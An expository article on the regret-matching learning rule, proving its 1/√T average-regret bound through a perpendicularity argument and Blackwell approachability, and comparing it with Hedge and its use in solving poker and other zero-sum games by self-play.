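# The 1/√T regret bound for regret matching and its use in solving games

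## What are regret, regret matching and the games they are used to solve?

Regret matching is a rule for choosing repeatedly from the same set of actions. Before each round, the learner calculates how much more it would have earned so far if it had played a given action in every round. This difference is the learner's regret for that action. The learner then picks at random among the actions with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret. Whatever the payoffs are, the learner's regret per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

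This guarantee is mostly of interest because of games. When two learners play a zero-sum game such as poker and both have little regret, their average play is close to an equilibrium, so a computer can find good strategies by using the rule to play against itself. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) traces several landmark programs to variants of the rule. Cepheus nearly solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, Libratus beat top professionals at the no-limit version, and Obscuro is the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which each player sees only part of the board.

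### Repeated choice and regret

The learner has a finite set A of actions, whose size is written |A|. In round t, the learner commits to a probability distribution p_t over the actions and then sees the payoff u_t(a) of every action a. The learner's payoff for the round is the expected payoff, Σ p_t(a)·u_t(a). Farina (2021), in *Blackwell approachability and regret minimization on simplex domains*, describes a learner as an object with two operations, one that outputs the next distribution and one that takes in the list of payoffs.

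The payoffs in this setting can come from any source. They may follow a pattern, or an adversary may choose them knowing both the learner's rule and the distribution the learner has just chosen.

A learner has full-information feedback if it sees the payoff of every action, including those it did not take. With bandit feedback, it sees only the payoff of the action it took, like a gambler at a row of slot machines, and this makes learning slower. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004) studied a closely related problem in which total regret over n rounds grows like √n if the learner sees the whole cost function after each round. For a learner that sees only the cost of its own choice, they bounded the expected regret by a multiple of n^(3/4). A program that solves a small game has full information because it can use the rules to work out what every action would have earned.

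External regret after T rounds is the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the total payoff the learner received:

R_T = max over a of Σ u_t(a) − Σ p_t·u_t

Both sums run over rounds 1 to T, and p_t·u_t is the learner's expected payoff in round t. Average regret is R_T/T.

Regret compares a learner with the best fixed action, which is a weaker benchmark than perfect foresight. Suppose one action pays 1 in odd rounds and the other pays 1 in even rounds. Over T rounds, someone with perfect foresight would earn T, while either action played throughout would earn about T/2. A learner who tosses a coin each round also earns about T/2, so their regret is about zero. No learner can guarantee matching perfect foresight, because an adversary can always put the payoff on the action the learner is less likely to choose. A learner can keep up with the best fixed action, and can even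 beat it by switching at the right moments, which makes the regret negative.

The learner has to randomize. Gordon (2005) points out in *No-regret algorithms for structured prediction problems* that a deterministic rule for choosing between two options cannot guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. An adversary who can predict each choice can give it a reward of 0 and the other option a reward of 1. After T rounds the learner's total reward is 0, while at least one of the two options has a total of T/2 or more, so the regret is at least T/2.

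A rule is "Hannan consistent", or "no-regret", if its average regret has a limit no greater than zero against every sequence of payoffs. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) uses regret matching because it has this property, to solve the small simultaneous-move games that come up inside a tree search.

### The rule and its bound

After each round the learner computes the instantaneous regret vector, which has one entry per action:

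r_t(a) = u_t(a) − p_t·u_t

Adding up these vectors over all rounds so far gives the cumulative regret R_t(a) of each action. The external regret is simply the largest entry of this running total. Regret matching sets the next distribution to

p_{t+1}(a) = max(R_t(a), 0) / Σ max(R_t(b), 0)

where the sum runs over all actions b. If no action has positive regret, the learner plays all of them with equal probability.

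Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example, with a payoff of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In round 1 the learner plays each move with equal probability and the opponent plays rock. The learner's expected payoff is 0, while paper would have won and scissors would have lost, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. Only paper has positive regret, so the learner plays it with certainty in round 2. The table continues the example for two more rounds against an opponent who happens to guess well. Each triple lists the values for rock, paper and scissors in that order.

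| Round | Learner's probabilities | Opponent's move | Payoffs of the actions | Learner's payoff | Cumulative regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | rock | 0, 1, −1 | 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | scissors | 1, −1, 0 | −1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | paper | −1, 0, 1 | −2/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |

After round 3 all the regrets are equal, so the learner again plays each action with equal probability. The external regret is 5/3, or 5/9 per round.

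In round 3 the learner still plays paper a third of the time, although rock has twice its regret. Hart and Mas-Colell, the economists who named the procedure, emphasized this feature. Older rules such as fictitious play always choose the best reply to the opponent's past behaviour, and can jump from one action to another when two are nearly tied. Regret matching spreads its probability over every action that would have earned more than the learner did, so small changes in the regrets change play only slightly, as long as the regrets themselves are not tiny.

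The formula also has no parameters to tune. If every payoff is multiplied by 100, the regrets grow a hundredfold too, but their proportions stay the same, so the learner's play doesn't change. Nguyen and colleagues consider this one of the rule's main practical advantages over gradient-based methods, whose step size has to suit the scale of the payoffs.

The bound that gives this whole subject its shape appears in the appendix to Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, a paper of 2007. For a learner who uses regret matching,

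average regret after T rounds ≤ Δ√|A| / √T

The payoff range Δ is the largest difference between the payoffs of two actions in the same round. The bound is proportional to Δ, so it is a hundred times larger when the same stakes are measured in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same bonus to every action's payoff in a round changes neither Δ nor the regrets. The bound grows with the square root of the number of actions, so four times as many actions double it. It is inversely proportional to the square root of T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

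In rock-paper-scissors, Δ is 2 and |A| is 3, so the bound is 2 after three rounds, well above the 5/9 in the table. It falls to 0.1 after 1,200 rounds and 0.05 after 4,800. The total regret can keep growing, up to Δ√(|A|·T), but the average regret per round must approach zero.

The inequality holds for every T, and the learner need not know in advance how long the game will last. It also holds with certainty for any sequence of payoffs, because it concerns the learner's expected payoff in each round. If the learner instead draws an action from p_t each round, its payoff also depends on chance, and any guarantee can only hold with high probability. Zinkevich and colleagues note that the original theorem behind the rule, from the 1950s, was also probabilistic.

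### Zero-sum games and self-play

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. If both players move once and at the same time, a matrix M describes the game. The row player picks a row, the column player picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the row player's payoff. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over rows or columns. If the row player uses mixed strategy x and the column player uses y, the row player's expected payoff is xᵀMy.

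A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability 1/3. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by switching alone. Every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium, and the row player's expected payoff is the same in all of them. This payoff is called the value of the game. A row player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least the value on average, whatever the opponent does, and a column player who uses one loses at most the value on average. This is why "solving" such a game means finding an equilibrium.

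The usual yardstick for how close a pair of strategies has come is the Nash gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to a best response:

gap(x, y) = max over rows i of (My)_i − min over columns j of (Mᵀx)_j

Nguyen and colleagues call it the duality gap. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If both players always play rock, each could win 1 by changing to paper, so the gap is 1 + 1 = 2.

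Self-play computes equilibria by running one copy of a learning rule for each player. In round t, the row player's copy receives the payoff vector My_t, which lists what each row would have earned against the column player's current strategy, and the column player's copy receives −Mᵀx_t. Each copy's payoffs keep changing in response to its own play, so a guarantee that assumed steady or random payoffs would not apply. The regret bound requires neither assumption.

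If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, the players' average strategies over all rounds form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game. The strategies they use in any particular round may be far from equilibrium. In other games, low regret generally leads only to a looser kind of equilibrium in which the players' actions may be correlated, as *When Are We Near Nash?* (2026) explains.

### Games with hidden information

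Poker has several moves in sequence, a shuffled deck, and cards that only one player can see. Game theorists represent such a game as a tree rather than a matrix, and call it an extensive-form game. Each branching point is a player's decision or a chance event, each branch is a possible action or chance outcome, and each endpoint lists the payoffs.

Gordon's *No-regret Algorithms for Online Convex Programs* uses a small game called one-card poker. Two players, the gambler and the dealer, each put $1 into the pot and receive one card from a deck of 13. The gambler bets $0 or $1, and then the dealer does the same. If the gambler bet nothing and the dealer bet $1, the gambler gets a second chance to put in $1. A player who refuses to match a bet folds and loses the first dollar. Otherwise the higher card wins. Playing this game well requires bluffing, and therefore randomizing.

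The tree starts with 156 possible deals, since there are 13 cards for the gambler and 12 remaining ones for the dealer. If the gambler holds a seven, the gambler cannot tell apart twelve positions in the tree, one for each card the dealer might have. Together they form an information set, also called a decision point. A player has to use the same probabilities at every position in an information set, because acting differently would take knowledge the player lacks. The gambler has 26 information sets, 13 for the first turn and 13 for the second. The dealer also has 26, one for each combination of card and opening bet. A strategy assigns a probability distribution over the available actions to each of the player's information sets.

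Perfect recall is the further condition that no player forgets what they knew or did earlier. A gambler who reaches the second turn still knows the card and that the first bet was $0. If the game's description grouped second-turn positions with different cards together, the gambler would in effect have forgotten the card, and the game would lack perfect recall. Zinkevich and colleagues consider only finite zero-sum games with perfect recall, and their proof uses this condition.

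One can apply regret matching directly to any extensive-form game by turning it into a matrix game in which each row is a plan that fixes an action at every information set, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. In one-card poker, the gambler has two options at each of 26 information sets, which gives 2^26 plans, about 67 million. Payoffs run from −$2 to $2, so Δ is at most 4, and √|A| is 8,192. Bringing the bound down to ten cents per hand would take about 107 billion rounds, with 67 million regrets to update in each. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, so regret matching was of little use for poker until somebody found a way to avoid this conversion.

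Gordon avoided this problem with a relative of regret matching that treats a player's whole strategy as one point in a convex set. The experiments with one-card poker show how minimizing regret differs from playing an equilibrium. Against a gambler with a fixed strategy, the learning dealer soon won more than the value of the game by exploiting the gambler's mistakes, and did not settle on an equilibrium strategy. When both sides learned, their average strategies approached equilibrium, at which the gambler loses about 6.4 cents per hand. On the way there, each player repeatedly learned to exploit a weakness in the other and opened a smaller one in its own play. These are two typical runs of about 250 hands, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

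### Origins, from the 1950s to 2007

Comparing a player with the best fixed action goes back to James Hannan, who proved in 1957 that a player can do asymptotically as well as that action whatever the others do. David Blackwell had published his approachability theorem a year earlier. For repeated games with a vector of payoffs in each round, it gives the condition under which a player can steer the average vector into a chosen convex set. Blackwell showed that Hannan's result follows from this theorem. If the vector lists the player's regrets, the target set contains the vectors in which no regret is positive.

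The name "regret-matching" is much younger. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, published by Hart and Mas-Colell in 2000, introduced it for a different procedure from the one that now goes by that name. Their aim was to reach a correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Robert Aumann. In such an equilibrium, a referee draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own part, and no player gains by disobeying. Under the paper's main procedure, a player who last played j calculates how much more they would have earned by playing k every time they had played j. The player switches to k with a probability proportional to that regret, and otherwise stays with j. If every player does this, the frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. However, an adversary who knows the procedure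 can keep a player's regrets positive forever.

The rule used today keeps one regret per action and gives the last move no special role. Hart and Mas-Colell describe it in the discussion section of the same paper as a "particularly simple procedure". They state as Theorem B that it is Hannan consistent against any opponents, and omit the proof because it resembles an earlier one. They give no explicit constant, but remark that expected regrets for a related procedure are of the order of 1/√t.

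The constant came from Gordon's work of 2005 to 2007. Gordon studied a family of learning rules that each have a potential function, which measures how far the regrets are above zero. The learner takes the potential's gradient and scales it to get a valid strategy. If the potential is half the sum of the squared positive regrets, its gradient is the vector of positive regrets, and the rule is regret matching. An exponential potential gives Hedge, another well-known rule. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Gordon derives a total regret of at most √(td) after t rounds with d actions. Dividing by t gives the bound above with Δ = 1.

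Gordon's family also covers extensive-form games, but there each step requires a projection onto the set of valid strategies, an optimization problem that takes a lot of computation in a game the size of poker. Zinkevich, Johanson, Bowling and Piccione removed the projection in 2007. They ran a separate copy of regret matching at every information set, with payoffs adjusted for how likely chance and the opponent are to lead there, and showed that low regret at each information set keeps regret low in the whole game. With this method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), they solved simplified versions of limit hold'em with as many as 10^12 states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. They cite Gordon for the bound on regret matching itself instead of proving it.

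An older result by the same first author is easy to mistake for this one. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) analyses a learner who picks a point from a convex set each round, then takes a small step along the latest gradient, moving back to the nearest point of the set if the step leads outside. The learner's total regret is at most a constant times D·G·√T, where D is the diameter of the set and G is the length of the longest gradient. Zinkevich also applied the method to repeated games, where the set consists of the probability distributions over the actions, with diameter √2, and the gradient is the list of payoffs. The gradient's length is at most Δ√|A| once each round's payoffs are shifted so that the lowest is zero. The bound on total regret is then Δ√|A|·√T up to a constant, the same as for regret matching.

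The two learners still behave differently. After the first round of rock-paper-scissors in the table, gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 moves from equal probabilities to about 0.33, 0.43 and 0.23, while regret matching puts all its probability on paper. The gradient method needs a suitable sequence of step sizes for its guarantee, whereas regret matching has no step size. The 2007 bound is for regret matching, and its proof relies on work by Blackwell and Gordon.

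## Why does average regret fall at least as fast as 1/√T?

The direct proof below is short and uses little more than the expansion of a square. Zinkevich and colleagues cite a proof by Gordon for their Theorem 8, but it covers a whole family of learning rules and is more abstract than regret matching requires. The direct proof also gives a slightly stronger result than Theorem 8, because it bounds all the positive regrets together and the bound depends on the payoffs that actually occur.

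### The proof

External regret is the largest of the cumulative regrets R_T(a), and it is awkward to track because the action with the largest regret can change from round to round. The proof instead tracks a smoother quantity, the length of the vector v_t of positive cumulative regrets. This vector has entries v_t(a) = max(R_t(a), 0), and its length ‖v_t‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. No entry of a vector exceeds the vector's length, so the external regret after T rounds is at most ‖v_T‖, and it is enough to show that ‖v_T‖ stays small.

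The key step is that v_t is always perpendicular to the next instantaneous regret vector r_{t+1}. Let s be the sum of the entries of v_t, and suppose it is positive. Regret matching sets p_{t+1} = v_t/s, so v_t = s·p_{t+1}, and therefore

v_t·r_{t+1} = Σ v_t(a)·u_{t+1}(a) − (p_{t+1}·u_{t+1})·Σ v_t(a) = s·(p_{t+1}·u_{t+1}) − (p_{t+1}·u_{t+1})·s = 0

The payoffs cancel, whatever they are. If no regret is positive, v_t is the zero vector and the product is zero anyway.

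Suppose, for example, that two actions have regrets of 2 and 1, so the learner plays them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. If they now pay 0 and 9, the learner's expected payoff is 3. The regrets change by −3 and 6, and weighting these changes by the old regrets gives 2·(−3) + 1·6 = 0. The first action has twice the weight in the learner's expected payoff, so that payoff is closer to the first action's, and the first action's regret changes by half as much. Kroer (2020), in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching*, derives the cancellation from pairs of actions. The amount by which action a beats action b enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and under regret matching both terms have the same weight, v_t(a)·v_t(b)/s, so they cancel.

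The next step limits how much v_t can grow in one round. An action's new cumulative regret is R_t(a) + r_{t+1}(a), which is at most v_t(a) + r_{t+1}(a). If the new regret is positive, then v_{t+1}(a) is no larger than this sum. If it is not, v_{t+1}(a) is zero. In both cases the square of v_{t+1}(a) is at most the square of v_t(a) + r_{t+1}(a). Adding up over the actions gives

‖v_{t+1}‖² ≤ ‖v_t + r_{t+1}‖² = ‖v_t‖² + 2·v_t·r_{t+1} + ‖r_{t+1}‖² = ‖v_t‖² + ‖r_{t+1}‖²

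The middle term vanishes because the two vectors are perpendicular. The squared length of v_t therefore grows by at most the squared length of the new regret vector. It starts at zero, so after T rounds

external regret ≤ ‖v_T‖ ≤ √(‖r_1‖² + … + ‖r_T‖²)

The last step is to bound each r_t. The learner's expected payoff lies between the lowest and highest payoffs of the round, so every entry of r_t lies between −Δ and Δ, and ‖r_t‖² is at most |A|Δ². The sum over T rounds is therefore at most |A|Δ²T, and the square root of that sum is at most Δ√(|A|·T). Dividing by T gives the bound on average regret, Δ√|A|/√T.

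The square root of T comes from Pythagoras' theorem. Someone who takes T steps of length 1 in the same direction ends up T away from the start. If every step is instead at a right angle to the line back to the start, the squared distance grows by 1 per step, and the walker ends up only √T away. A learner who keeps playing a bad action is like the first walker, because each round adds regret for the same better action. Regret matching keeps the regret added in each round at a right angle to the regret accumulated so far, even when an adversary picks the payoffs.

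*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) states the result in the stronger form, which bounds the length of the whole vector. For m actions and payoffs with a range of 1, the bound is ‖v_T‖ ≤ √(mT) for both regret matching and its variant RM+.

### Three rounds by hand

Suppose there are three actions, and each pays 1 in one round and 0 in the others. The table shows regret matching over these rounds. The last two columns compare the squared length of v_t with the limit from the proof.

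| Round | Strategy | Payoffs | Instantaneous regrets | Cumulative regrets | ‖v_t‖² | Limit on ‖v_t‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2/3, 2/3, −1/3 | 8/9 | 5/3 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 4/3 | 8/3 |

The learner earned 1/3 in round 1 and nothing afterwards, while playing any single action in every round would have earned 1 in total. The external regret is therefore 2/3. The proof's limit is √(8/3), about 1.63, and the worst-case bound Δ√(|A|·T) is √9 = 3.

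The gap between 2/3 and 3 has three causes. First, the worst-case bound allows every entry of every regret vector to be as large as Δ, but in rounds 2 and 3 only one entry differs from zero. Using the actual regret vectors lowers the limit from 3 to 1.63. Second, the limit doesn't account for negative regrets. When the third action pays 1, its total regret rises from −1/3 to 2/3, and only the 2/3 counts towards the length. The true length of v_3 is therefore √(4/3), about 1.15. Third, the length is √3 times the largest entry, because all three regrets are equal.

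The square root of the summed squares is a data-dependent bound, which is smaller when the payoffs produce shorter regret vectors. Farina gives a slightly looser bound, Ω√T, where Ω is the length of the longest regret vector so far. In the example, Ω is 1 and T is 3, so this bound is √3, about 1.73.

The difference can be much larger when the stakes vary between rounds. Suppose the payoffs of three actions differ by at most 1 in 9,999 rounds and by 100 in a single round. Since Δ is the largest difference in any round, the worst-case bound on total regret is 100·√30,000, or about 17,300. The sum of squares is at most 3·(9,999 + 10,000), and its square root gives a bound of about 245. Rounds in which all actions have the same payoff add nothing to the sum. Regret matching achieves the smaller bound without modification and without knowing Δ.

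### The same proof as geometry

The same right angle appears in the approachability theorem, which Blackwell proved for repeated games with vector payoffs in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). Vectors have no natural order, so the player tries to bring the payoff vector into a given convex set rather than seek the highest payoff.

In a single round this is often impossible. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010) give a simple example in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*. The player picks a number x between 0 and 1, the opponent picks y, and the payoff vector is (x, y). The target is the diagonal, where both entries are equal. A player who knew y would pick x = y, but no fixed x works against every y. In repeated play, however, the player can copy the opponent's previous number each round. The averages of x and y after T rounds then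 differ by at most 1/T, so the average payoff vector converges to the diagonal.

A set is approachable if the player can shrink the distance between the average payoff vector and the set to zero over time, whatever the opponent does. By Blackwell's theorem, a closed convex set is approachable exactly when every halfspace that contains it is forceable. A halfspace is all the points on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. It is forceable if some mixed action keeps the payoff vector inside it against every move of the opponent.

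The proof of the theorem gives a strategy for when the average payoff vector is outside the target. The player finds the point of the target nearest to the average and draws a boundary through it, at a right angle to the line from that point to the average. The player then plays an action that forces the next payoff vector into the halfspace on the target's side of the boundary, which pulls the average towards the target.

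In regret minimization, the payoff vector is the instantaneous regret vector and the target is the non-positive orthant, the set of vectors with no positive entry. With two actions, this set is the lower left quarter of the plane.

The nearest point of this set is easy to find, because it only takes replacing each positive entry with zero. The line from that point to the average is then the vector of positive average regrets, v_t/t, and the halfspace consists of all vectors z with v_t·z ≤ 0. To force it, the learner needs a distribution p for which

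v_t·u − (p·u)·s ≤ 0 for every payoff vector u

where s is again the sum of the entries of v_t. If this inequality holds for u and for −u, it must be an equality, and an equality for all u leaves only p = v_t/s. Regret matching is therefore the only way to force the halfspace against unrestricted payoffs. The next regret vector always lands exactly on the boundary, which is the right angle from the first proof.

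For example, with average regrets of 0.2 and 0.1, the nearest point of the target is the origin, and the learner plays the two actions with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. With regrets of 0.2 and −0.1, the nearest point is (0, −0.1) and the boundary is the vertical axis. The learner then plays the first action with certainty, which makes that action's instantaneous regret zero.

Both proofs also track the distance from the regrets to the same target. For the average regret vector, this distance is ‖v_t‖/t, and Farina shows that Blackwell's strategy keeps it at or below Ω/√T. Gordon's potential for regret matching is ‖v_t‖²/2, half the squared distance from the cumulative regrets to the target. Gordon's general theorem limits the growth of any potential that does not curve too sharply, as long as each new regret vector does not, on average, have a positive inner product with the potential's gradient.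 For regret matching, this inner product is zero.

An equivalent form of Blackwell's theorem explains why low regret is possible. Abernethy and colleagues use the minimax theorem to show that every halfspace containing a closed convex set is forceable exactly when a player who knew the opponent's move in advance could always reach the set in a single round. A learner who knew the next payoffs could play the best action and have no positive regret. The theorem therefore guarantees that a learner who doesn't know them can still drive average positive regret to zero in the long run.

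Abernethy and colleagues prove that any no-regret algorithm for linear payoffs on a convex set can be converted into an approachability algorithm, and vice versa. Their conversion from approachability to regret can loosen the regret bound by a constant factor that depends on the size of the learner's set. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) examines how well such conversions preserve exact rates. For regret matching, the approachability rate applies directly to average regret, because average regret is never larger than the distance to the orthant.

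Regret can also be measured with functions other than Euclidean length. *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1999) describes a family of rules that approach the same target, each with its own potential. Some of them make the probabilities proportional to a power of the positive regrets, and regret matching is the case in which the power is 1. The family excludes the rule that tracks only the largest regret, because its potential has corners where two actions tie. That rule is fictitious play, which is not Hannan consistent.

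Their proof uses a first-order approximation and establishes convergence without a rate. The expansion of squared length has no remainder term, so the rate follows directly. *Bounds for Regret-Matching Algorithms* (Greenwald, Li and Marks, 2006) derives explicit bounds for rules based on powers and exponentials without using Taylor's theorem.

### Why the positive regrets never shrink

The right angle also prevents v_t from getting shorter. Multiply each action's new cumulative regret by v_t(a) and add up the results:

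Σ v_t(a)·R_{t+1}(a) = Σ v_t(a)·R_t(a) + v_t·r_{t+1} = ‖v_t‖²

The last product is zero, and v_t(a)·R_t(a) is the square of v_t(a) for every action. Replacing R_{t+1}(a) with its positive part can only increase the left side, so v_t·v_{t+1} ≥ ‖v_t‖². The product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and it follows that ‖v_{t+1}‖ ≥ ‖v_t‖. Expanding ‖v_{t+1} − v_t‖² gives a sharper version:

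‖v_{t+1}‖² ≥ ‖v_t‖² + ‖v_{t+1} − v_t‖²

The length stays the same only if v_t itself does not change. In the three-round example, the squared length rises by 4/9 each time.

When a learner starts with equal probabilities, its instantaneous regrets add up to zero, so the first round with unequal payoffs leaves at least one action with positive regret. Some regret is always positive after that, so the rule to play uniformly when no regret is positive matters only at the beginning. The learner's total payoff therefore stays below that of the best fixed action, which other learners can sometimes beat. The average regret of regret matching approaches zero only because its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

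Anagnostides and colleagues prove a stronger version for RM+, in which the squared length grows each round by at least the squared length of the positive part of r_{t+1}. Under plain regret matching, it can grow by less. In round 2 of the example, the positive part of the new regret vector has a squared length of 1, but ‖v_t‖² rises by only 4/9 because the second action starts from −1/3. For optimization problems, they can guarantee that a step of RM+ improves the objective once the regret vector is long enough, and the growth rules out an endless cycle among short vectors.

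### What the proof does not assume

Regret matching has no learning rate to set and does not use the number of rounds, which some other rules need in their basic form. In Gordon's general theorem, a potential that grows with the square of the distance from the target immediately gives total regret of order √T. If the potential grows only linearly, as Hedge's exponential one does, Gordon obtains this rate by setting a learning rate based on the number of rounds, so the learner must know that number in advance.

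The proof also applies whatever the source of the payoffs, because the cancellation works for any u_t. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that it applies even if several opponents coordinate their moves.

The choice of strategy when no regret is positive doesn't affect the bound either. Zinkevich and colleagues use equal probabilities, Farina allows any distribution, and Anagnostides and colleagues keep the previous strategy.

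The learner must know the payoff of every action and calculate its own expected payoff exactly. If it uses estimated payoffs, the cancellation is no longer exact, and the errors must be analyzed separately.

### Drawing one action instead of evaluating a distribution

In actual play, the player draws a single action from p_t and receives that action's payoff instead of the expected value p_t·u_t. The guarantee then holds only if the opponent fixes the payoffs before that draw, though the opponent may know p_t and all earlier draws. An opponent who sees the draw first can make the regret grow in proportion to T, just as against a deterministic rule.

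Suppose the learner still updates its regrets with the expected payoff and uses the draw only to act. The original bound continues to hold for the expected payoffs. What the learner actually receives differs from them by a sum of chance errors, each with a mean of zero given the past. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard limit on such sums, the average regret is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

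Δ√|A|/√T + Δ√(ln(1/δ)/(2T))

In rock-paper-scissors with 1,200 rounds, the first term is 0.1, and the second adds about 0.09 for 99 percent certainty. Both terms shrink like 1/√T, so luck affects the constant but not the rate. The blog post *Que-sais je?* (2017) proves a high-probability rate of the same order for general games with vector payoffs, using a modified version of Blackwell's strategy.

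The learner can instead compute its regrets from the payoff of the action it drew. The new regret vector is then perpendicular to v_t only on average. In the example, the cumulative regrets after round 2 are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. If the first action now pays 1 and the others pay 0, drawing the first action gives new regrets of 0, −1 and −1, whose dot product with v_2 is −2/3. Drawing the second gives 1, 0 and 0, and the dot product is 2/3. Each draw has probability 1/2, so the mean dot product is zero. The squared length of v_t can now jump up or down, but its expected growth per round is still at most |A|Δ², so the original bound holds for the expected average regret.

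Hart and Mas-Colell prove that with this kind of play, the average payoff vector converges to the target with probability one. Their proof uses a version of the law of large numbers for dependent events. They also show that convergence is uniform, meaning that for any desired accuracy, the same number of rounds is enough in expectation against every opponent.

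## How does the bound grow with the number of actions and the payoff range?

The bound Δ√|A|/√T grows linearly with the payoff range Δ and with the square root of the number of actions |A|. No learning rule can improve on the linear dependence on Δ, because regret is measured in units of payoff. Some rules do improve on the dependence on |A|, with a worst-case regret that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of |A|. For a decision with 1,000 actions, their bound is about 17 times smaller than that of regret matching.

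### Payoffs in dollars or in cents

Regret matching plays the same way whether the payoffs are in dollars or in cents. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) defines an algorithm as scale-invariant if, for every sequence of payoffs, multiplying all the payoffs by any constant c > 0 leaves its strategies unchanged. Regret matching has this property, so the learner doesn't need to know Δ, although Δ appears in its regret bound.

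The property requires the regrets to start at zero. If one action started with a regret of 1, that initial regret would affect the learner's choices much more with payoffs in dollars than with the same payoffs in cents.

The factor c must also be the same in every round, because a single round with high stakes can outweigh many rounds with low ones. Suppose two actions pay 100 and 0 in the first round, and 0 and 1 in every later round. The learner starts with equal probabilities, so its regrets after the first round are 50 and −50. It then plays the first action with certainty for the next 51 rounds, while the second action's regret rises by 1 per round. This is reasonable by the standard of external regret, since the first action's total of 100 is still higher.

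Zhang and colleagues explain informally why RM+, the variant that resets negative regrets to zero, adjusts automatically to the scale of the payoffs. They rewrite it as an approximate form of gradient ascent whose step size is one divided by the length of the regret vector. That length grows roughly as the square root of the sum of the squared instantaneous regrets. The step size therefore starts large and shrinks over the rounds, and multiplying the payoffs by a hundred makes it a hundred times smaller.

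### Hedge and its learning rate

*Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) calls Hedge, also known as exponential weights or multiplicative weights, the canonical no-regret algorithm. Hedge plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η·G(a)), where G(a) is the action's total payoff so far and η is a positive number called the learning rate. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 has the same effect as multiplying η by 100, so Hedge with a fixed learning rate is not scale-invariant.

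The proof of its regret bound tracks the sum W of all the weights exp(η·G(a)). At the start every weight is 1 and W = |A|. In round t, W grows by the factor Σ p_t(a)·exp(η·u_t(a)). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random quantities with a limited range, shows that this factor is at most exp(η·p_t·u_t + η²Δ²/8). After T rounds, therefore,

ln W ≤ ln|A| + η·(learner's total payoff) + η²Δ²T/8

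W is also at least as large as the weight of the best action alone, so ln W ≥ η·(best action's total payoff). Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η gives

external regret ≤ ln|A|/η + ηΔ²T/8

A higher learning rate makes the first term smaller and the second one larger. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln|A|/T)/Δ, where it equals Δ√(T ln|A|/2). Published versions differ in the constant. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses a simpler inequality to prove a bound twice as large, and leaves the sharper bound as an exercise.

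The best learning rate η depends on both Δ and T. If η is c times too large or too small, the bound grows by a factor of (c + 1/c)/2. An error by a factor of 2 raises the bound by only 25 percent. But if someone tunes Hedge for payoffs in dollars and then gives it payoffs in cents, η is 100 times too large and the bound is 50 times larger than it would be with the best rate. Hedge then nearly always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, much like fictitious play.

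A fixed learning rate also limits how far average regret is guaranteed to fall. Dividing the bound by T leaves the term ηΔ²/8, which doesn't shrink as T grows. Marks (2008) points out in *No-Regret Learning and Game-Theoretic Equilibria* that regret matching therefore eventually has the better guarantee. With ten actions and η tuned for 1,000 rounds, it does so after about 29,000 rounds.

Variants of Hedge avoid both problems. *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* (2021) describes a well-known version whose learning rate in round t is proportional to √(ln|A|/t). It does not need T, and its regret is still of order √(T ln|A|). Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2006), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, derive bounds for exponential weights that require no prior knowledge of the payoffs. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, mentions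 NormalHedge, another parameter-free relative, and adds that tuning Hedge's parameter for a particular game can significantly improve its performance. Hedge therefore needs modifications to work without advance knowledge, whereas regret matching does not.

### Why |A| can be replaced by |A| − 1

The last step of the proof for regret matching allowed all |A| entries of the instantaneous regret vector to be as large as Δ. But if the learner draws a single action, its regret for that action in that round is zero, so at most |A| − 1 entries are nonzero. Marks uses this to replace |A| with |A| − 1 in the bound.

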